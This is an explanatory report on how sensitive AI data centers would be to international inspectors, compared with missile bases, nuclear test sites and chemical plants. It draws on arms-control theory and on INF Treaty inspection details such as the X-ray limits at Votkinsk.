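# How sensitive AI data centers are compared with nuclear and chemical weapons sites

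## What would inspectors check at an AI data center, and why compare it with a weapons site?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of specialized chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. If countries agree to limit what anyone may do with those chips, each will want evidence that the others are keeping their word, and most plans for getting it involve sending people to look. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven of them. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the commonest kind of AI chip.)

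Rival states have let each other's inspectors into secret missile bases, nuclear test sites, chemical plants and uranium enrichment plants. Unlike AI data centers, these sites have a long record of what inspectors learned and what the host state (the country where the site is) tried to keep from them.

### What stands inside, and who uses it

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images and building permits, treats buildings as one data center if they are within about 10 km of each other, share an owner or operator, and house hardware specialized for AI. The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. A standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates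 mounted on the chips, and large chillers or cooling towers outside release the heat into the air. This outdoor equipment makes a big site easy to spot from space, though outsiders often cannot tell who is using the computers inside, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

The 99 sites in Epoch AI's public database can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment, more than New York City uses at its peak. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that is the usual unit of measure. "AI compute" means such chips and the calculations they perform.

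Training a model means feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers inside it, called model weights, until its answers are good. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. The process that produces them is called a training run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent run for a leading language model at about 10^26 calculations. Running the finished model, called inference, takes roughly 10^14 calculations per answer, so one training run takes about as much computing as a trillion answers.

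Most chips that can do one of these jobs can do the other, and developers also use them for experiments that never become products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between research and serving its users. Even within research, final training runs take less than a quarter of spending at the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures. An inspector looking for one large training run would therefore have to distinguish it from many other workloads (the jobs running on a data center's chips).

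Those jobs often belong to someone other than the data center's owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used. Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI is the tenant. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 and shares it with Anthropic, a rival, according to Epoch AI's list of owners and users. Google splits its chips between its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside cloud customers.

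The tenant can be foreign, too. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, owns a site being built for OpenAI's use in the United Arab Emirates. Many of the secrets at that site would be American, even though the host state would be the Emirates.

### An example rule

What an inspector needs to see depends on the rule being enforced. A good example is the reference case in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada. The United States and China must each declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. Failing to do either is a violation. The rule sets no cap, so both countries may keep training larger models as long as neither surprises the other.

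Companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access to a site if the figures suggested a violation. Some proposals are far stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, want a coalition led by the same two countries to restrict the scale of training and halt dangerous research.

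Daley leaves the amount of computation open. Suppose the two governments set it at 10^26 calculations, about the size of a recent leading run. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of the Abilene site, once complete, at 2 × 10^21 calculations per second. At that speed the run would take

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^21 per second) = 50,000 seconds,

or about 14 hours. Real training falls well short of a chip's top speed, and a developer would rarely give a whole site to one run, so days or weeks is more realistic. Even so, a violation could begin and end between two monthly visits. A missile that an inspector overlooks in March is probably still there in April, whereas a training run leaves behind only records and a file of weights that anyone with access can copy elsewhere. Inspectors under this rule would have to check what the chips did over time, which is a more searching task than counting them.

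Daley raises two questions about the threshold that have no settled answer: how the parties should add up a run that a developer spreads over several sites, and what happens when better algorithms get the same capability from less computation.

As of early December 2026, no agreement provides for international inspections of AI data centers. So far, governments have only held talks and made appeals. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Two months later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side explained how that would work.

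Also in September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission made a broader appeal. They asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, which has more large AI data centers than any other country, did not join (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*).

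*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026) concludes that verification arrangements acceptable to the United States and China still need research, testing and the involvement of public authorities. Former weapons inspectors can report what they saw, but nobody can yet do so for AI data centers. Claims about what inspectors would learn there therefore rest on analysis of how the sites work and on indirect evidence, such as how carefully companies and armies guard the same information today.

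### How inspectors would check the rule

Countries can do some checking without anyone's permission through national technical means, which are their own ways of monitoring from outside, traditionally with satellites and seismic sensors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to cover whistleblowers, electricity use, customs records and large payments for hardware.

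These methods are best at finding buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite images reliable for sites that draw more than 10 megawatts and doubtful below that. They also report that Epoch AI's search of public sources, which targeted only large sites, had located 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Finding a building does little to show whether it complies with the example rule, because a picture of a chiller cannot show whether the chips inside spent the week answering customers' questions or training a new model. Test-ban negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963, when seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake.

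On-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit to check that an agreement is being kept, are meant to close that gap. They vary in depth. In the shallowest, inspectors could count chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, describes all this as possible almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy, also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

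Inspectors could go deeper by reading the logs of what the chips did, or by rerunning part of a declared workload on a computer that both sides trust and checking whether the result matches. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes the deepest access in the recent literature, under which developers would submit their training and all the code to inspectors. That proposal is designed for a different rule, a ban on certain research methods, and the example rule may not require as much access.

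According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must confirm that a state's declared uses of large-scale compute are what it says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centers. The second check is awkward because, to show that a known site hosted no secret training run, the host state has to account for what the chips were doing instead, and much of that work may have nothing to do with the agreement. Inspectors can count chips today, but the state can't yet prove what the chips computed without exposing that work. Baker and colleagues think that chip features and attached sensors could eventually supply this proof confidentially, but they expect a determined state to be able to get around such devices until engineers make substantial progress.

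Collateral information is anything an inspection reveals beyond whether the agreement is being kept. It is usually limited through managed access, which lets the host cover equipment, escort the inspectors and restrict their routes, within agreed limits. At a data center, the host might put a screen in front of some racks, or keep a hall locked while the inspectors read its power meter. These limits matter most in a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that one party requests because it suspects a violation. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include them.

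### The weapons inspections used for comparison

People who design AI inspections already borrow from weapons treaties. Baker and colleagues built their framework by modifying one from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-affiliated nuclear inspectorate, and MIRI likens visits to data centers to those under START. The regimes with the most to offer are these:

- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and opened missile bases to inspectors; it ended in 2019.
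- START (1991) and New START (2010) limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed inspections of the bases that held them; New START expired in February 2026.
- The test-ban treaties restrict nuclear explosions, from the 1974 limit on the size of underground tests to the comprehensive ban of 1996, which is still not in force.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors to commercial chemical plants as well as weapons sites.
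- Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, including at uranium enrichment plants.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) draws the analogy because in both fields, information about the other side may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. Chemical and enrichment plants resemble a data center more closely than a missile silo does. A silo has one owner and one military purpose, while inspectors at these plants look for a weapons program inside a business.

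Daley notes that some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. In AI, one side may hope for a lasting lead, which would give it less reason to accept restraint. The weapons record is therefore a better guide to what inspectors can see than to whether governments will want an agreement.

### Three kinds of secret

The collateral information at an AI data center falls roughly into three kinds.

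Economic data covers how many chips the site holds, how busy they are, how often they fail, where the power comes from and who rents the capacity. Combined across a country's sites, these figures show how much AI compute the country could mobilize in a crisis and where the bottlenecks are.

Military workloads are computing jobs run for armed forces and intelligence agencies. Their content is secret, and the fact that they run at a particular site is often secret too.

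Research progress is what a developer knows and how far it has got. It includes the model weights, the training code and data, experimental results and when the next model will be ready.

Daley expects a monitor of the example rule to touch all of these kinds, because the evidence it would want (chip inventories, connections between chips, utilization, network traffic and the training workload itself) bears on each. A single fact can also belong to more than one kind. If every chip at a site runs at full load for two months, a rival learns something about the country's capacity and can guess that a new model is on the way. The same fact is also a military secret if the tenant is a defense ministry.

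These secrets also have different owners. Harack observes that states fear exposing weak points in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage. A government negotiating an inspection agreement would be bargaining with both.

### Damage and resistance

The damage a disclosure would do is separate from how hard a government would resist the inspection. Sensitivity depends on what a rival could do with the information and how much the loss would harm the state or company that held it. A government can resist by refusing to sign an agreement, insisting on fewer visits, or turning inspectors away at the gate. Discussions of AI inspections easily confuse sensitivity with resistance by assuming that governments fight hardest to protect their most valuable secrets.

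A government deciding whether to admit inspectors weighs what they would learn against what its own inspectors would learn on the other side. It might accept a damaging disclosure in return for reliable warning of a rival's training runs. Its position in the AI race also matters. According to Daley, a state that expects a large and lasting lead has little incentive to join a warning agreement, while the state behind it may welcome one, even if both would expose the same kinds of information. Wasil and colleagues also point to distrust between the countries and how worried each is about AI itself.

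The party harmed by a leak may not be the one that decides whether to allow inspections. A leaked training method could erase a company's lead but do its government little harm, so the company would object and the government might sign an agreement anyway. A government could also refuse inspections that would reveal nothing of value, because it dislikes foreign inspections on principle, because opponents at home would attack any agreement, or because it is cheating. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show that there was a valuable secret to protect.

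## How can checking one thing give away another?

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons is the need to guard secrets unrelated to compliance.

Access sufficient to prove that a state is complying with an arms agreement may also expose secrets a rival can use. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they use it to explain why rivals arm instead of bargaining. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, though rivals who bargained could settle their disputes on the same terms and keep the money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but that doesn't explain why a state that wants to prove it is not arming would refuse inspections.

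### The two states in the model

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states with a dispute to settle. State B (the host) can arm itself, and state A (the monitoring state) wants to know whether the host is doing so.

In each round of the game, the monitoring state either offers the host a settlement or takes costly action against it, such as a war, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the host decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. A host that accepts then decides whether to spend money on arming. If the attempt fails, the host can try again in the next round. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, and the monitoring state has to offer better terms from then on.

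The monitoring state can see these attempts only imperfectly. If the host stays closed, the monitoring state has to rely on its own spies and satellites. If the host opens up, inspectors, overflights or official declarations raise the chance of catching an attempt, but they may also reveal things that would help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race, such as a weak point in a base's defenses.

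Without an agreement, the host arms and stays closed to inspectors because openness would weaken it in a conflict, and the monitoring state would then attack or offer it less. The host isn't staying closed to hide the arming, since both sides already know it will arm, as Coe and Vaynman point out in an online appendix to the article.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

An agreement gives the host a reward for not arming, and the monitoring state takes the reward away if it catches the host cheating. When spies and satellites can catch cheating often enough, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspections at all. The condition for one is

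δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and G is how much better off the host is after succeeding than after being punished. On the left, S is the total value the deal saves the two sides, so it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. The host loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, since success is public, or if the attempt fails and the monitoring state detects it, which happens with probability τ. The number δ, which is below 1, discounts payoffs that arrive a round later.

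Raising τ raises the left side, so the host would cheat if transparency fell below some minimum level. That minimum is higher when the host could arm quickly or when success would greatly change the balance of power. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter more when there are supposed to be none.

If spies and satellites don't show the monitoring state enough, the host has to let inspectors in, which puts the host at risk. The more the inspectors see, the better the monitoring state would do in a conflict. Past a certain level of openness, it would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. It may promise not to, but the host can't hold it to that promise, so the host refuses to open up that far. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum transparency the monitoring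 state needs is no higher than the maximum openness that is safe for the host.

Coe and Vaynman count only secrets that change how the two sides would fare against each other. They count a company's loss only if it also weakens the country.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented, and the arithmetic is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model. It treats each lost secret as a direct harm to the host, whereas in their model the limit on openness comes from what the monitoring state would do with the information.

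Suppose that cheating gains the host 3 if inspectors miss it and costs the host 1 if they catch it. If they catch it with probability p, cheating is worth on average

3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p.

This falls to zero at p = 0.75, so inspectors have to detect at least 75% of violations. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 2 to the host, not counting any secrets the host gives away.

For example, a scanner at a missile factory's gate might detect 80% of violations and expose secrets worth 1. That detection rate is enough to deter cheating, and the host gains 2 from the deal but loses 1 in secrets, for a net gain of 1, so a deal is possible.

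At an AI data center, inspectors might instead read full logs of every workload. They would also detect 80% of violations this way, but the logs would expose secrets worth 3. The host would lose 1 by signing, so it refuses, even though it did not intend to cheat.

If the host filters the logs so that inspectors still detect 80% of violations but learn secrets worth only 1.5, the host gains 0.5 and a deal is possible again. But if filtering cut detection to 70%, cheating would be worth 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, and the monitoring state could not rely on the agreement, however little the host gave away.

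### Why temptation alone does not rule out a deal

Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring reveals nothing useful beyond compliance, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. If the gain from undetected cheating in the invented example rises from 3 to 99, inspectors have to detect 99% of violations, which may require visits to any building at any hour. But the host loses nothing by allowing these visits if they expose no other secrets.

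Their argument covers even a host that could build a decisive weapon quickly while the monitoring state was slow to respond. If monitoring is perfect and the host cheats, the monitoring state sees this at once and responds as slowly as it would have without an agreement. It is no worse off militarily for having signed, and the host is no better off for having cheated. Keeping the deal saves both states the cost of the weapon and of the response. Since the host strictly prefers the deal to having none, a small chance of getting away with cheating would not tempt it, so monitoring never has to be quite perfect.

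This result is less reassuring for AI than it looks. Coe and Vaynman assume that the chance of detection can reach 100% with enough access, which is doubtful when a training run can end before inspectors arrive. They also assume that an agreement saves both sides the cost of arming, but the example rule doesn't cap training, so it may not save either side anything. The rule's main benefit is warning. Daley assumes that both sides already share an interest in warning, and says that verification cannot create one.

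The model also assumes that inspections cost nothing to run, that monitoring never produces a false alarm, and that both states know how much an inspection would reveal. Coe and Vaynman think that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain because a host could keep the rules and be punished anyway. Real governments have to guess how much an inspection would reveal, and a host that overestimates the danger will refuse a visit that would have done it little harm.

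### What makes the trade-off severe

Some bans are harder to check than others, even when they concern the same weapon. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production is slow, takes place in a small number of large plants, and is hard to disguise. Turning the material into a bomb is quick, takes little space and can pass for conventional explosives testing. Checking the second ban therefore requires far more intrusion, and inspectors might have to search many military bases.

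The damage from a visit also depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman call other secrets "colocated" when they are in the same place as the thing being inspected. If a base has both missiles and a radar station, for example, a visit exposes both. Colocation is the biggest problem at weapons factories, military bases and the offices of a regime's security services.

The harm an inspection can do also depends on how much outsiders already know. Coe and Vaynman describe a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the sites to be inspected and play no part in defense. Inspectors there would learn little that was both new and damaging. In a country where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites, the same visit might reveal the state of the economy, corruption in government or dissent among officers. In the appendix, they extend the model to two states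 that can each arm and admit inspectors, and find that there is no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either one. A deal between an open country and a closed one may therefore depend on how much inspection the closed one can accept.

AI data centers don't fully fit either description. Most belong to companies, which in Coe and Vaynman's account should make inspections safer, but some of those companies also work for armies and spy agencies. Unrelated secrets can also be unusually close to what inspectors need to check. At a missile base, such a secret may be in the next building, which the host can lock, while in a data center it may be in the next rack or on the same chips an hour later.

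Daley adds that the severity can change while an agreement is in force. A series of bare compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine them with satellite images, hiring records and power use. The rival could also store the reports and reanalyze them years later with better AI. The host therefore has to consider what a future system might infer, and will probably release less. That leaves the monitoring state less certain, so it asks for more access. Better analysis tools can therefore leave less room for agreement.

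Coe and Vaynman name three things that ease the problem. A third party can inspect the sites and report only whether the host is complying, if both sides trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. Better satellites and sensors can make some visits unnecessary. Open societies are easier to check from outside, so two open rivals should reach agreement more easily. They tested their theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the Cold War superpowers, and the great powers between the world wars.

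### Scoring technologies

It would help a negotiator to know in advance how severe the trade-off will be for a given technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to predict this in *Dual Use Deception* by scoring weapon technologies high or low on two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. Armor and heavy guns distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. To score it, Vaynman and Volpe ask whether the military and civilian versions differ in their physical features, development, or deployment, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more, which raises the minimum transparency in Coe and Vaynman's model.

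Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's range of uses and its cost, since cheap technologies spread. Long-range rockets have low integration because they have two main uses, carrying warheads and launching things into space, while ships have high integration because they have hundreds. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the host, which lowers the maximum openness that is safe. Other equipment may share the inspected technology's design and weaknesses, and a widely used technology tends to be near other sensitive things. For example, inspectors at a civilian drone factory could also estimate how many military drones the country could build in a war, or learn trade secrets about batteries and motors.

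Vaynman and Volpe used the two scores to sort 24 technologies into four zones. Five of these (rockets, space systems, biotechnology, drones and firearms) changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | High | Low | 2 | Agreements on both |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | 6 | Three agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections; none on the other three |
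| Disclosure constraint | High | High | 16 | Agreements on all, three of them imposed on defeated countries; the rest relied on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Dead zone | Low | High | 5 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with no system for verifying it |

Vaynman and Volpe chose the technologies using existing lists of military technology, then checked their selection against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They wrote a case study of each technology, following a codebook. Under the codebook, the researcher defines the technology, traces its history, judges each attribute in each period, combines the judgments into a high or low score, and looks for any attempt at an agreement. When the attributes supported different scores, the researcher decided which mattered most.

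By Vaynman and Volpe's own grading, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

### Technologies that changed zones

Rockets and satellites are more informative than the totals because each moved from one zone to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the country's long-range missiles. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect both missile and space sites. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s new missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

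Satellites, by contrast, became harder to check over time. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. Later spacecraft could maneuver and dock, so a craft able to repair a satellite could also wreck one. Armies and businesses meanwhile came to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. At one point Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that the disclosures from inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

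Other things changed in those years too. American reconnaissance satellites improved during the 1960s, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with making the missile limits possible. Vaynman and Volpe reply with a 1971 US intelligence estimate that attributes the new clarity to differences in the rockets and launch sites themselves. Relations between the superpowers collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which could explain some of the failure to limit anti-satellite weapons. But the disputes over what counted as a weapon began before the invasion, so hostility cannot be the whole explanation.

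### Why nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but niche

Every reason Vaynman and Volpe list for low distinguishability applies to nuclear technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. Civilian and weapons programs require largely the same work until the last stage, when engineers build the explosive device. In 1963 American intelligence judged the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". The more material a country has accumulated, the faster it can switch to making weapons.

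Yet nuclear technology also has few uses. The plants that make and process nuclear fuel are used to produce electricity, explosives and radioisotopes (radioactive materials used in medicine and industry), and Vaynman and Volpe note that this list has not grown in seventy years. The plants are expensive, and their owners keep them apart from other activities, often for safety. An inspector who visits one learns a lot about the country's ability to make a bomb but very little about its tanks, aircraft or wider economy.

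In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They did not mention any danger to the rest of their defenses. They also saw a benefit in being inspected, because proof that West Germany was not building a bomb would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

Being able to follow the material also helps inspectors. In 1965 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission outlined a way to check a centrifuge plant largely from its perimeter, by measuring the electricity and uranium going in and the enriched and leftover uranium coming out. A data center's power meter can't provide a similar check because it cannot show which workload used the electricity.

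### What the scores cannot prove

Vaynman and Volpe ask what difference technology makes to whether countries reach an agreement, with everything else equal. They do not claim that technology decides the outcome. Other conditions always differ across the 29 episodes, which span five centuries. Only two of the episodes fall in the permissive zone, both from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

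Some of the predictions are also hard to disprove. Vaynman and Volpe expect "modest" prospects for limiting technologies that are hard to distinguish but niche, and they count both the nuclear agreements and the failure to limit rockets in 1964 as strong support.

The placement of chemical and biological weapons is a more serious problem for anyone interested in commercial sites. Both technologies get the same scores in the data set for the period after 1953: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons, which have an agreement with inspections, in the zone where agreement is possible, and biological weapons, which have an agreement without inspections, in the dead zone. They justify the placement of chemical weapons by saying that these have a niche military role, but they say the same of biological weapons. A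 negotiator could not have worked out from the scores alone which of the two treaties could have inspectors.

The data set does not include AI chips because it covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components or means of production. In the appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give sample scores for some of the excluded technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, and both fall in the dead zone. They warn against counting these cases as evidence for the theory, because governments had little reason to limit the technologies. If AI has now given governments a reason, the long absence of agreements on computers is weak evidence about whether one is possible.

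Vaynman and Volpe conclude their article by forecasting that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They reason that inspectors could tell a military AI system from a civilian one only by looking inside it, and that AI will be so widespread that doing so would expose much else. Their forecast is about military uses of AI, but the example rule covers any large training run, whoever ordered it. Inspectors enforcing that rule would have to identify large training runs, and a run's size leaves more outward signs than its military or civilian purpose does.

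Daley places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is a big fixed installation that is hard to hide, like a silo. But it can do both permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment, like a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

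## What did foreign inspectors learn at missile bases and nuclear test sites?

From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors stood at the gates of each other's missile factories, looked into each other's missile canisters and ran cables down beside each other's nuclear bombs. They worked for their own governments and reported directly to them, which is normal for agreements between two countries. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyzed a database of 33 arms control treaties and found that two-party treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties among many countries use an international body's inspectors in just under half of cases.

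With an adversary at the gate, negotiators had to settle in advance, sometimes to the centimeter, what the visitors could see.

### The watch at Votkinsk

In the INF Treaty's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, the United States declared 689 intermediate-range missiles and the Soviet Union declared 826, including those in storage. Both countries then destroyed these missiles in front of inspectors, but a factory could still have made more in secret. The treaty therefore let each side post up to 30 inspectors outside one factory in the other's country, day and night, for up to 13 years.

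The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals. The plant there had assembled three of the banned missile types, including the SS-20, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the US On-Site Inspection Agency's official history. The plant still assembled the SS-25, whose range was too long for the treaty to cover. The inspectors could stop large vehicles at the gate and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant.

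Each missile left the plant by rail, sealed in a launch canister. The SS-20 had two stages (sections with their own rocket motors) and the SS-25 had three, but their first stages were physically similar. The canisters were about the same size and weight, and the railcars looked alike. The Americans worried that the Soviets might put an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister, and measuring the outside could not rule that out. The second stage was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25, so inspectors had to detect a 20-centimeter difference inside a closed canister.

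Opening every canister would have answered the question, but it would also have given the Americans a regular look at one of the Soviet Union's most modern missiles. The negotiators agreed that eight times a year the Americans could pick a missile and have the end of its canister opened. They could X-ray the others.

### What the scanner could show

The two governments set the limits of the X-ray in December 1989, in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. A cable pulled the railcar past CargoScan, the American scanner, at about 18 centimeters per second. The image could cover the length of the second stage's cylinder, plus 25 centimeters at one end and 7 at the other. Within that length, it could show only the top and bottom of the missile, and a band 139 centimeters wide along the middle had to stay blank.

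To work out the stage's length, the inspectors needed only the four points in this picture where the curved ends of the motor casing met the edges of the blank band. The middle of a solid-fuel motor holds the propellant, whose internal shape affects how the motor burns. A full X-ray would have helped American engineers estimate the missile's performance without helping the inspectors tell an SS-25 from an SS-20.

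The Soviets could enforce the limits themselves. They marked the railcar to show where the beam should start and stop, and they could shield the parts of the missile that were off limits. Before each scan they attached radiation detectors to the outside of the car, some inside the permitted zone and some beyond it, and both sides read them afterwards. If the beam had strayed, the Americans had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, then scan again. The Americans also had to tell the Soviets whenever they switched the machine on, even for a test.

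These protections made the inspectors' findings somewhat less certain. If the scanner broke down and the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could usually leave without a scan. The exceptions were faults that the Soviets had caused and events outside anyone's control.

Although all this was in writing, the scanner caused the worst dispute of the Votkinsk inspections. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to the operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and storing images on magnetic tape. On March 1 they declined to move a railcar into the scanner. The railcar sat in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, until the Soviets took it away on March 9. Two more missiles left unscanned the same day.

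The Americans did get the first canister opened. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from Washington and Moscow spent five days at Votkinsk revising the procedures. The scanner was working by the end of the month. The objection to storing images on tape is the most relevant one for data centers, because a rival could reanalyze a stored image for years. Daley has the same worry about compliance reports.

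The American inspectors also learned some incidental information at the gate that no shield could block. The Soviets had to announce every railcar that held a missile as large and heavy as an SS-20, so the inspectors could count the SS-25s as they came out. By keeping such a count, a military planner can learn how fast the other side is adding missiles, and a change in the rate may be an early sign of a new policy.

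The inspectors learned less about the surrounding country. They lived on about two and a half acres, had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave, and always had an escort. But no negotiated rule covered hospitals. A nurse who joined the American team in 1991 later described studying the local medical system from the inside and writing up an opinion of it, to find out what care the inspectors could count on.

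### The other gate, in Utah

Soviet inspectors kept the same watch at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles, until 1987. The United States offered the plant for reciprocity. Unlike the Soviet Union, it had no permitted missile that looked like a banned one.

Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the company site at Magna. The inspectors checked vehicle sizes with cameras, measuring rods and tape. If a vehicle could hold something at least 3.25 meters long and 1.02 meters across, roughly the size of the longest Pershing II stage, they could look inside and measure the cargo. Once the inspectors had measured one nitroglycerin truck of each type, trucks carrying nitroglycerin did not have to stop.

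The arrangement let the Soviets see large rocket motors directly, while the Americans at Votkinsk could usually see them only by X-ray. In exchange, the Soviets had no scanner at Magna. Either government could cancel this exchange and ask for a scanner there instead, but the *Memorandum of Agreement* already barred it from resolving details finer than 10 millimeters. The host was thus protected by limits on the image's detail as well as on the area it covered.

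### Neutrons at the missile bases

At Soviet bases, where SS-25 canisters could hold armed missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the neutrons coming through the canister differed in strength and pattern between the two missiles.

The two sides first measured two missiles of each type to get benchmark readings. On later visits, inspectors could take readings at up to ten points on a level plane beside the canister and up to four along its top. If any reading differed from the SS-25 benchmark by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. On each visit, the inspectors also chose one canister to be opened regardless of its readings.

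A 50% tolerance is very loose for a scientific measurement, but it was enough to distinguish one warhead from three, and it let inspectors do their job without precise data on the warhead. Before a detector could be used, the Americans had to bring three, from which the Soviets bought one to examine. The Soviets then had 30 days to decide whether to allow that model. At both factories and bases, the host could reject any device able to perform "functions unconnected with the inspection requirements".

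The Americans nevertheless took home neutron readings from around live Soviet warheads. Under New START, signed two decades later, inspectors used neutron detectors only on objects that were supposed to be something other than warheads.

### A visit to a New START base

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The earlier START treaty had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whether or not the missile carried that many. This count was easy to check but inaccurate. In July 2009 the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads under the old rules, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Under New START, the two sides counted the warheads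 actually on each missile, so they had to exchange lists of how many each missile carried and let inspectors check them.

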